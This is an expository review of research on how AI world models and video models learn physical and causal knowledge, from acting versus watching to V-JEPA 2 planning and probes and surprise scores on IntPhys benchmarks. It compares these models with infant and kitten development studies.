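Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave 306 adults an on-screen machine and four objects. Some of the objects, called nexioms, could switch the machine on. Under one rule any nexiom was enough, and under the other all of them had to be on the machine together. The researchers split the participants into three groups of 102. The first group chose which objects to test. Each person in the second group watched the tests of someone in the first. Those in the third group proposed tests, but then saw the outcomes of another person's tests instead of their own. Under the harder rule, where the machine needs all its nexioms, the results were:

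| | Named exactly the right objects | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw another person's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

A hidden common cause can't explain why the watchers did worse, because they saw real interventions with the same results as the people they watched. More likely, the tests they saw were chosen to answer someone else's questions. The third group's results show that planning experiments helps little by itself. Their score was 12%, not far above the 6% expected from picking one of the 16 possible sets of objects at random. A robot that learns through play gets data structured like the first group's, since each action comes with its own result.

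The study also tested six language models, all since superseded, and let them choose their own tests in all 288 trials. Under the harder rule, GPT-5 got both the objects and the rule right in 22 of 24 trials and DeepSeek-chat in 1 of 24, compared with 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests. Because the models always chose their tests, these results don't measure how much choosing helped. They do show that being able to experiment isn't enough if a learner experiments badly or draws the wrong conclusions.

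*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares acting with watching for machines that learn from images. The system saw images of simulated scenes, including one described by seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a light. Labels identified the variables, and the system had to work out which caused which. Observation can leave this undecided even without hidden causes. If a bell and a light always go on together, the recordings fit "the bell triggers the light" as well as "the light triggers the bell". Silencing the bell and checking whether the light still goes on can settle the matter.

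In a controlled domino test, Ding and colleagues gave the system either extra interventions or the same number of extra observations. With 1,800 or 3,600 extra interventions, the system recovered the true causal graph, but with the extra observations it could not determine the direction of six links. Choosing the most informative interventions was no more efficient than going through the variables in turn. The system did worse on other scenes, such as one with a spring, where nine links were missing, wrongly added or reversed.

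These conditions made learning easier than it would be for a robot at play, which gets no labels identifying the variables. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it doesn't apply to the café example. The experiment is good evidence that interventions carry information about causal direction that observations lack, but it doesn't show that a robot could extract this information from a week of pushing cups.

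### A robot that learned mostly from video

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, can plan reasonably well despite having had hardly any experience of actions. It is the best-known evidence that acting isn't essential for most physical knowledge.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. First, an encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latent description of blanked-out parts of a clip. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings from the DROID collection of remote-controlled robot arms. At each step, the predictor received the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening, and had to predict the latent state of the next frame.

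The robot plans from a photograph of the goal. It samples hundreds of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted latent state is closest to the goal's. After ten rounds of refinement, it carries out the best action, looks again and replans. The researchers tested this method on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations and had been trained on all of DROID. Each result below covers 20 trials.

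| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

This result shows that a robot doesn't have to learn its physics mainly by acting. It also fits the café example, because hidden common causes are rare in this task. When a gripper moves left in a video, hardly anything but the arm's own motors could have moved it, so watching is nearly as good as acting. The second stage was still necessary because, according to Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), after the first stage the model could predict how a scene might develop, but not what a particular action would do to it.

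The robot also had a lot of help from people. For picking and placing, they supplied photographs of two intermediate steps as well as the goal. They tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way "left" is. They also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were unlike those in the training data. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model's predictions favoured a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. Replanning after every step makes up for an error like this when the robot is reaching for a cup. It would help less when the robot is pushing an object near the edge of a table, because the object can fall before the robot replans.

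All of these tasks are about where things end up, which a photograph can show. The 62 hours came from people carrying out tasks, not from play. Assran and colleagues did not test whether the model could predict a spill or a breakage.

### Models that hardly use the action

V-JEPA 2-AC must use the action to some extent, or its plans would not work. But a model can receive the action as an input and predict its recordings accurately while barely using the action.

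*AnyGoal* (2026) explains how this can happen. Suppose that whenever a mug comes near the edge in the recordings, the operator pulls it back. The image alone then gives away what happens next, and a model that always predicts a safe mug will always be right. Write $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the true chance that action $a$ turns situation $s$ into $s'$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the operator's habits. The model can fit the data by learning the average over those habits:

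$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

This model's predictions no longer depend on the robot's action. Even if the robot pushes the mug outwards, the model will predict that it stays on the table.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a model that predicts outcomes without using the action has an error that no amount of training can remove, as long as the actions under consideration lead to different outcomes. If a planner is equally likely to consider pulling and pushing, and pulling always saves the mug while pushing always drops it, the best such a model can do is predict a 50% chance of falling for both. Each prediction is then missing one bit of information, which is all there is to know about whether the mug falls.

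Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for a subtler version of the problem in trained models. They held a recorded situation and its outcome fixed, changed the action slightly, and checked whether the model's prediction error went up. Often they could find a nearby action that gave a lower error than the action that had really produced the outcome. When they ran both actions in a simulator, the nearby action led to a result further from the recorded outcome, so a planner relying on the model would choose the worse action.

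The most extreme case Wang, Gao and colleagues tested was a model trained on prediction error alone. On a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block to a target, its plans succeeded 2% of the time, while random actions succeeded 3% of the time. Such a model can give every image the same latent state, which makes every prediction perfect and every action equivalent. LeWM, an existing model with a safeguard against this collapse, reached 81%. The researchers then added a penalty that applies when altered actions fit the recorded outcomes better on average than the real actions do. It needs no new recordings. The penalty raised LeWM's success rate on the block task only slightly, from 81% to 83.2%, but it raised another model, SMWM, from 82% to 95.8% on a strict version of a two-room navigation task.

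*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested three action-conditioned models on 256 episodes per task, and reversing the action raised the prediction error of all three, so these models do use the action. Changing an object's colour also raised their error, even though nothing physical had changed. The result for reversed actions is compatible with the findings of Wang, Gao and colleagues, because reversing an action is a large change and they searched for small ones. A model may well distinguish a push from a pull but not a 10-centimetre push from a 12-centimetre one, and near the edge of a table those two centimetres can decide whether the mug falls.

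Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a measure for exactly this. They change an action by a small amount and compare the true change in the outcome, $\Delta$, with the change that the model predicts, $\hat\Delta$:

$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1 because it predicts that a different action would change nothing. If a harder push moves a mug 2 centimetres further and the model predicts only half a centimetre further, the score is 0.75.

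They used the measure to find out which training data make a model sensitive to its actions. In simulation, they retrained one world model's predictor on 100,000 interactions of three kinds: a sweep over a uniform grid of the workspace, expert demonstrations, and similar demonstrations with random noise added to each action. The two models trained on demonstrations had similar errors when predicting ordinary runs. But the one trained on noisy actions was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when pushing a cube, and about 48% better when inserting a peg. The grid sweep came last on both counts, probably because its data were spread too thinly. This is preliminary work on two tasks, but it suggests that variation helps most when it is close to what the robot will do.

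The two demonstration-trained models would have scored about the same on an ordinary test of prediction error. The new measure distinguishes them, but it requires trying a second action from an identical starting state. For now, it works only in simulation, because once a real mug has gone over the edge and spilled, we can't restore the exact scene to test a gentler push.

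## Do self-supervised models contain physical concepts, and do their predictions use them?

Two common methods need only a trained model and some recordings, unlike Gaggar, Berry and Murphey's measure. A linear probe tests whether the latent state contains a given variable, such as the position of a mug. A surprise score measures how far the model's prediction is from what happens next, and is meant to check whether the model predicts such variables correctly.

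Most of the models in this section were trained on video and never acted, so their results can't be credited to play. The exceptions are LeWorldModel and two similar models, which take actions as input but learned from stored recordings.

### What a probe can read

To build a linear probe for whether a cup is hot, a researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled clips and collects the latent state $z$ for each clip. The researcher then fits a classifier that can only weight the numbers in $z$ and add them up:

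$$P(\text{hot} \mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. If the classifier does well on new clips, $z$ contains information about heat in a form easy to read. The classifier has to be simple because a large network given the same state might compute the answer itself.

Even a simple probe may detect something other than the concept it is meant to test for. In the café from the previous section, 90% of hot cups had sleeves and 90% of cold cups didn't, so a probe fitted to that footage could score 90% on temperature just by detecting sleeves. If the staff tossed a coin to decide which cups got sleeves, its score would drop to 50%. Researchers therefore run the same probe on something that should not contain the answer, such as simple colour statistics, and check that it fails.

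A probe can show that a model's state contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* Suppose a robot's latent state consists of two numbers: the mug's position, and a value that is 1 if a child is beside the table and 0 otherwise. The predictor might update the mug's position correctly but always output 0 for the child. A probe on the encoder's state would then detect the child every time, even though every rollout left the child out. If a child is there in only one frame out of a hundred, this mistake adds very little to the average error, so training may never correct it.

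### What a surprise score measures

Developmental psychologists show infants a possible event and an impossible one and compare how long they look at each. The violation-of-expectation test for models replaces looking time with prediction error. The model receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the latent states of the later frames. The tester then measures the distance between these predictions and the encoded real frames, which is the surprise score. For a pair of clips that differ only in whether the event is possible, the comparison is:

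$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

If $S$ is positive, the model gets the pair right. Guessing would be right half the time.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that rules out some shortcuts. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, and a brick blocks the path in one pair of clips but not in the other. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing direction is possible only with it. A model that always has a higher error for one of these movements will therefore get one pair right and the other wrong.

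The "surprise" score measures prediction error, which can rise for reasons other than a violation of physics, such as a cluttered scene, a fast object or an unusual colour. The paired clips are meant to cancel out these other causes, but this works only if the clips match in everything except the physics.

### The case for physical concepts

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Both models learned by filling in blanked-out parts of videos. Without any training on the tests, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on the GRASP benchmark and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video scored only slightly better than untrained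 networks.

They also broke down the results by physical property, using a smaller V-JEPA trained on instructional videos:

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects move without jumps | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
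| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

When the researchers cut the training set from about 15 years of footage to 128 hours, the model still scored over 70% on every property they considered. The scores are best cases, however, because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that worked best for each property, as they did for the other models.

The missing properties matter most for predicting harm. On GRASP, V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or collisions. Mugs break when they hit something, and most kitchen injuries involve some contact. Garrido and colleagues suggest that contact between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or too quick for the model's frame rate. They also say an agent may have to handle objects to learn how they interact, and suggest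 giving the model actions as an input.

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found physical information in models that had not been trained to predict the future. Video diffusion models generate a clip by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To test real clips, they ran this process backwards, from clip to noise, and probed the model's internal states along the way. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, a probe on the diffusion model WAN-1.3B correctly classified 81.27% of clips as possible or impossible, compared with 71.36% for the same kind of probe on a version of V-JEPA 2. These probes judged each clip separately, which is harder than choosing between two clips, so their scores aren't directly comparable with V-JEPA's 98%.

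A diffusion model works on a compressed version of the video. Control probes on that compressed version scored 50%, no better than guessing. Probes could read information about what is physically possible only from the generator's own layers. Video generators still produce clips that break physical laws, so a model can contain this information without reliably using it.

It isn't settled which kind of training leads a model to encode the most physics. Punzo and colleagues also probed a diffusion model, LTX-Video, and with their most powerful probe it scored lower than V-JEPA on both benchmarks.

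### A model that takes actions

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model closer to a playing robot's. LeWM, introduced in the previous section, is a small action-conditioned model that learns from recorded images and actions without any reward. In Push-T, a test environment with a T-shaped block and a pusher, the researchers tried to read three physical quantities from the 192 numbers in the model's latent state. They measured accuracy by correlation, where 1 would be a perfect reading.

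| Quantity | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the pusher | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |

The latent state encodes the angle almost perfectly, but partly in a form that a linear probe can't recover, so a low linear score is weak evidence that information is missing. These quantities are also easy to learn, since they change whenever the pusher moves and the model can't predict the next image well without them. Nothing in Push-T can become hot or crack, so the result doesn't show whether a model like this would represent such properties.

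Maes and colleagues also ran a violation-of-expectation test. Prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported, but a sudden change of colour produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. The model seems more sensitive to physics than to appearance.

The colour tests in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* make this less certain. In 233 of 256 Push-T episodes, painting the block the same blue as the pusher raised LeWorldModel's error more than painting it orange, though the block's movement was unaffected. Another test compared a colour change and a wrong action, matched by how much each altered the image. The colour change raised the error of DINO-WM, another action-conditioned model, by 0.050, and the wrong action raised it by 0.003. For a third model, JEPA-WM, the figures were 0.017 and 0.003. A monitoring system that raised an alarm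 whenever prediction error jumped might therefore respond to a colour change, such as a new tablecloth, and miss a wrong action.

### A harder exam

By 2025, V-JEPA's scores on IntPhys were close to the maximum. IntPhys 2 tests four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move without jumps and can't pass through each other. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and backgrounds, many have a moving camera, and objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

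| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos-4B (generates video) | 85.4% | 49.4% |

The models' scores are the best of several runs. When the models had to judge single clips, as the people did, their scores were even closer to 50%. On a held-out set whose answers Bordes and colleagues did not release, people scored 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%.

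Limited memory may explain part of the drop, since these models process short windows of video and IntPhys 2 often hides the object for longer than earlier tests did. But the fall from 98.3% to 53.8% also suggests that the first score reflected a skill that works in plain scenes rather than a general grasp of object permanence.

Perhaps the models contain the right information, but prediction error is a poor way to extract it. On IntPhys 2, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* reports that a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible clips 57.9% of the time, or 54.8% when given only the original colours. The same probe on simple pixel statistics scored 50.0%. So V-JEPA 2 contains some information about whether an event is possible, but the linear probe recovers little more of it than the surprise score does. A probe for which of four colour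 treatments a clip had received was right 97.7% of the time.

Punzo and colleagues got better results on the same benchmark with a different kind of probe. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips scored above both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve in one scene out of six. Linear probes got between 31% and 51% of scenes right, depending on the model. A probe that could follow the clip through time reached 66.0% with V-JEPA 2 and 73.9% with VideoMAE, an older model trained to reconstruct pixels.

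The two studies got different results for VideoMAEv2. In one, a linear probe did no better than guessing, while in the other, a probe got half the scenes right, three times the chance rate. The studies fitted their probes differently, and Punzo and colleagues report the result from the best of four layers. A probe's score depends on its design as well as on the model, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

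### What happens to a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor separately. They rendered simple scenes in which a ball moves along a row, hid the strip ahead of the ball from the model, and had the predictor fill in the strip's latent states. They compared the prediction with the encoder's states for two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball continues along the strip and one in which it vanishes. They counted the ball as present if the prediction was closer to the first version.

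The table gives the share of 60 scenes in which the ball counted as present. The first three rows are for one size of the released model, and the last row is for the same model after extra training of the predictor on ordinary video.

| Time since the ball was visible | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| No ball in the scene (control) | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
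| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Moving ball, after extra training | 100% | 95% | 95% | 57% |

The moving ball disappeared from the prediction within 0.3 seconds. The other two model sizes lost it just as quickly and were worse at keeping a stationary ball. Copying the last visible frame would have done better.

When Xie and Alanwar closed a box over the ball, a linear probe on the encoder's state for the box could still tell whether there was a ball inside, with 91 to 100% accuracy for the next three and a half seconds. This information was available to the predictor, but hardly any of it reached the prediction. A probe fitted to the encoder's states and applied to the predictor's output for the same region found the ball in 2% of scenes after the box had been closed for half a second.

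The prediction for a moving ball kept a faint trace of the ball, but too little to bring it closer to the scene with the ball than to the scene without it. On a scale where 0 is the scene without the ball and 1 is the scene with it, the prediction was at 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after three seconds, compared with about 0.14 when there was no ball.

The predictor seems to fill gaps from what is visible around them at the same moment, rather than from the past. When the researchers showed the ball again at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only in the time slot just before the ball reappeared. When they also hid 90% of the rest of the frame, as in the model's original training, one of the three model sizes kept the ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds. With less background to copy from, it relied more on what had happened earlier.

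Xie and Alanwar then kept the encoder frozen and trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes of balls entering boxes, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Before this training, the ball counted as present in at most 5% of scenes when a moving box opened. Afterwards, it counted as present in every scene, and in 85 to 97% of scenes when the background came from real video.

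The repair takes little training, but the predictor may have learned a habit of filling in objects more than an ability to keep track of them. When the last frames showed that the strip was empty, the retrained predictor still tended to fill in a ball for the first 1.6 seconds. The extra training on ordinary video also affected how it predicted moving objects. After 0.8 seconds, it usually put a moving object back where it was last seen. If a child walks behind a kitchen counter, the original predictor would lose track of the child, and the retrained one would leave the child at the near end while the real child comes out at the far end.

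The model failed differently on videos of real hands. When a hand closed over a coin, the encoder kept little information about the coin, and a probe could detect it only 56 to 59% of the time. Retraining the predictor alone can't recover information that the encoder has dropped. After Xie and Alanwar also trained the encoder, the model could tell a coin left in the hand from one taken away beforehand, though they tested this on only a few events.

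The retraining also showed that a higher IntPhys score is not reliable evidence that a model has learned about hidden objects. Training with boxes raised the model's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training on scenes where nothing moved raised it to 93.8%, and that model was the worst of three retrained versions at keeping track of a hidden moving ball. Even training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised the score to 88.7%. On IntPhys 2, the model trained with boxes scored 51 to 54%, about the same as before.

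These results are for V-JEPA 2's original predictor. The researchers did not test the separate predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC, the version used for robot planning.

### Stopping and falling

The other late-2026 experiment, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether prediction error depends on what is physically possible or just on how things move. It used renderings of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, and these two movements were identical across settings. Stopping is normal with the platform but impossible with the opening, and the reverse is true of continuing to fall.

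V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the opening and on the platform. This is correct over the opening, since a ball shouldn't stop in mid-air, but backwards on the platform, where a ball that landed normally got a higher error than one that passed through a solid object. A plausible reason is that the model had just seen the ball falling, and falling further continues the same motion.

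The researchers then chose one error threshold on separate scenes and flagged every clip above it as impossible. Their accuracies and false-alarm rates imply roughly the following:

| What the ball does | Is it possible? | Clips flagged as impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Stops on the platform | Yes | 100% |
| Falls through the platform | No | 54% |
| Stops in mid-air over the opening | No | 99% |
| Falls through the opening | Yes | 38% |

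Accuracy averaged 53.9%, with 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, which is below chance. Testing only the opening would have suggested that the model had learned the concept of support fairly well. A robot that used the same threshold to trigger an alarm would often have raised it when an object landed safely.

This test shows that a model can get a good surprise score in one setting and a bad one when the movement stays the same but the correct answer changes. It doesn't prove that V-JEPA 2 lacks the concept of a solid surface, because it covers only one type of scene with a narrow range of colours and camera angles.

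### Physics or just motion?

Earlier successes may have a similar explanation. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that an object that teleports also breaks the usual patterns of motion in video, such as the smooth movement of patches of colour. A model could detect the jump without representing objects. The four-clip design doesn't prevent this, because objects cause a jump both when they suddenly appear and when they suddenly vanish.

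To separate the two explanations, Hu and colleagues transformed videos from GRASP and IntPhys in ways that preserve these patterns. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but turning a video upside down makes falling objects go up, and playing it backwards can make momentum look wrong. A model that has learned about gravity and inertia should therefore have a higher error for the upside-down and reversed videos but not for the mirrored ones. V-JEPA did this on GRASP. On IntPhys, where it had its best score, its error rose only for the mirrored videos.

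The GRASP result is hard to explain by motion statistics alone, so the objection doesn't rule out everything V-JEPA appeared to have learned. The objection most weakens the IntPhys result, which is also the one people cite most.

Magic tricks would be a good natural test, since they show apparently impossible events. Xie and Alanwar ran V-JEPA 2 on three collections of filmed tricks and found that its error followed the amount of movement in the picture, not the moments that people had rated as surprising. But more movement doesn't always mean more error. In a test on another set of videos in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, repeating a single frame gave a higher average error than the original moving clip.

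It also matters where in the picture the error occurs. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the usual score, averaged over the whole clip, with the error at the place and time of the impossible event. They tested a small V-JEPA, trained on video from children's head cameras, on 150 pairs. Early in training, the usual score got 66 pairs right, but in 19 of those the error at the event gave the wrong answer, and differences elsewhere in the picture produced the correct one. Another 24 pairs were right at the event but wrong on average. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs. Checking the location is still an easy precaution when using such a score as evidence of physical knowledge.

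### Information that never reaches the prediction

The encoder's state for the closed box represented the ball, but the predictor's output almost never did. This is the clearest case so far of a model containing a physical fact without using it to predict. The experiment with the platform and the opening gives less direct evidence of the same thing. Its researchers tested whether the distance between the possible and impossible clips in V-JEPA 2's latent state predicted the difference in surprise. Simpler facts about the clips explained 77.1% of the variation in that difference, and adding the distances raised this to 77.4%, which may be no improvement at all.

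A more direct test of use would be an intervention on the latent state. If a probe's weights $w$ point in the direction that means "child present", a researcher could move the state a little way in that direction and see how much the prediction changes:

$$\Delta = F(z + \alpha w, a) - F(z, a)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the predictor does not use that direction, even if the probe is accurate. A large $\Delta$ would show that the direction affects the prediction, but not that the model uses it correctly, because changing a state to one that would not occur naturally can disturb the prediction for other reasons.

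This difference matters for a robot that plans with rollouts. Suppose the robot with the mug of coffee swings its arm between the camera and the child on the floor, hiding the child for half a second. The encoder may still carry information about the child. But the planner compares predicted futures, and the child is missing from all of them if the predictor handles hidden objects the way V-JEPA 2's original one does. Pushing the mug towards the child's side of the table then looks as safe as pushing it away. A safety classifier could still detect the child from the encoder's current state, but not from the predicted states alone.

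## How does this compare with what children learn by playing?

Despite its training on video, V-JEPA 2's original predictor soon lost track of a hidden moving ball. Babies appear to keep track of hidden objects within a few months of birth, and children are the best-known example of learning through play. They also start out knowing nothing about hot drinks, so they are a useful comparison for the robot arm and its mug of coffee.

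### Physics that babies know before they can play much

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old babies a screen on a table that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. The rising screen hid the box, then either stopped where the box should have blocked it or kept going through the space the box should have filled until it lay flat. The babies looked longer at the second event, even though they had already grown tired of the full swing. Babies who saw both movements with no box in the way did not look longer at the full swing. Baillargeon later found the effect in some babies aged three and a half months.

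Researchers adapted the surprise score for models from this kind of experiment, and the experiments with babies have a similar weakness. A baby may look longer at an event because it contains more movement or because it is familiar, and critics of the drawbridge experiment have proposed both explanations. The result also has to fit with Jean Piaget's older finding that babies under about eight months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. Perhaps younger babies remember the toy but can't yet use the memory to plan a search. That would resemble V-JEPA 2, whose encoder kept information that its predictor did not use, though nobody has shown that the babies' failure and the model's have the same cause.

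Spelke later argued that some of this knowledge is innate. In her theory of core knowledge, babies start life expecting objects to hold together, to move along unbroken paths and not to pass through one another. The main alternative is that babies learn these things quickly from what they see. Results from very young babies don't settle the matter, because a baby of three and a half months, awake eight or nine hours a day, has already had about 900 hours to learn. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) grant that innate constraints would make causes easier to learn by leaving fewer hypotheses to search. But they object that causal learning is valuable because it goes beyond innate knowledge, to things like TV remotes.

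Neither side can rely much on play to explain the drawbridge result, because a five-month-old is only just learning to grasp a toy. The knowledge must have either evolved or come mostly from watching. Nobody in this dispute suggests that babies are born knowing that hot coffee burns.

Play becomes more important later in the first year. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall, or one that seemed to roll off a ledge and stay in the air. The babies then explored this toy more than a new one, and they were quicker to learn something new about it, such as the sound it made. Babies who had seen the toy behave normally did neither. Babies tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float.

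An artificial agent rewarded for prediction errors would return to a surprising toy too, but the babies also acted on the toy in ways that suited the kind of surprise. This looks more like testing a hypothesis than seeking novelty, and it would be an efficient way for a robot to learn which mugs break.

### Moving through a scene or being carried through it

Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on self-produced movement in 1963, using kittens. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from about three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten wore a harness attached to one end of a beam and walked around a central post. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end, so the first kitten's walking carried it round. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten caused the movement.

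The walking kittens put out their paws when the researchers lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and always stepped off a platform on its shallow side. The carried kittens did not reliably do any of this, and chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of running freely in the light, the carried kittens behaved normally too.

The experiment is strong evidence that an animal needs more than visual experience to learn to guide its paws by sight. It is weaker evidence about whether an animal has to move to learn how objects behave, which Held and Hein did not test. The carried kittens recovered quickly, so they may have learned a good deal from watching and only needed to connect it to their own movements. V-JEPA 2-AC similarly needed only a little robot data after training on a large amount of video.

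Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads for about two hours a week, between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model received the pictures but no record of the children's movements, so its experience was something like the carried kitten's. The researchers tested it and three other models on IntPhys 2, the harder test with possible and impossible clips.

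| Model | Training data | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera collection | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours of mixed video, plus images | 0.52 |
| People | | 0.96 |

The V-JEPA model trained on head-camera video did no better than guessing, so realistic childhood footage did not help. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by matching what they see to their own movements, and that models may also need data on actions or motion. They point to a newer collection of head-camera video that includes accelerometer readings.

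The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the models received action data. All four scored close to chance, so it's hard to tell what any of them lacked. The model trained on instructional video scored well above chance on the easier tests by Garrido and colleagues, so a score of 0.54 on IntPhys 2 doesn't mean that a model has learned no physics. Running the head-camera model on those easier tests would have been more informative. The training set was also small, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees as much as its 472 hours in under six weeks. The human score also doesn't come from babies, who might find IntPhys 2 quite hard.

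### Choosing what can be controlled

Babies enjoy making things happen. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot. Three-month-olds learned to kick to move it. In related studies, babies kept up the action after they stopped looking at the result, apart from a brief glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their own movements produced the effect, but not when it happened independently.

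Toddlers also find it easier to learn about causes from actions than from events that nobody causes. In one experiment that Yiu and colleagues describe, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, and a light came on. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car into the block. Other two-year-olds saw the car roll into the block by itself before the light came on. They learned to look towards the light in anticipation, but they did not push the car to turn it on. Children start to infer that they could do so at around four. So a two-year-old can learn that one event follows another without treating the first as a way to bring about the second, which is the distinction behind the café example.

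Yiu and colleagues think that one kind of intrinsic reward, called empowerment, explains much of this. An agent with this reward seeks out situations in which its actions determine what happens and in which it can bring about many different outcomes. The measure is the mutual information between action $A$ and outcome $O$, meaning how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears once the action is known:

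$$I(A;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

Their experiments used three on-screen machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a small, a medium and a large slot. If a child uses the slots equally often, the machines compare as follows, in bits:

| Machine | Uncertainty about the star's size | Uncertainty left once the slot is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
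| Makes a random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Makes a size that matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

The first machine is reliable but gives the user no choice, and the second makes a variety of things but doesn't let the user control which. Eighty children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched the machines work and then had to make new things with them. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults picked the right slot on the third machine, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The children also applied the rule to new material. When asked to make a dim light bulb, 48% chose a suitable slot, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

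In a second study, each machine had one feature the slots controlled and another that varied at random. Of 66 children, 73% chose the machine with controllable size to make bigger things, and 71% chose the one with controllable brightness to make brighter things. The children had learned to ignore variation they couldn't influence. The artificial agents in front of a flashing screen could do this only with the right reward.

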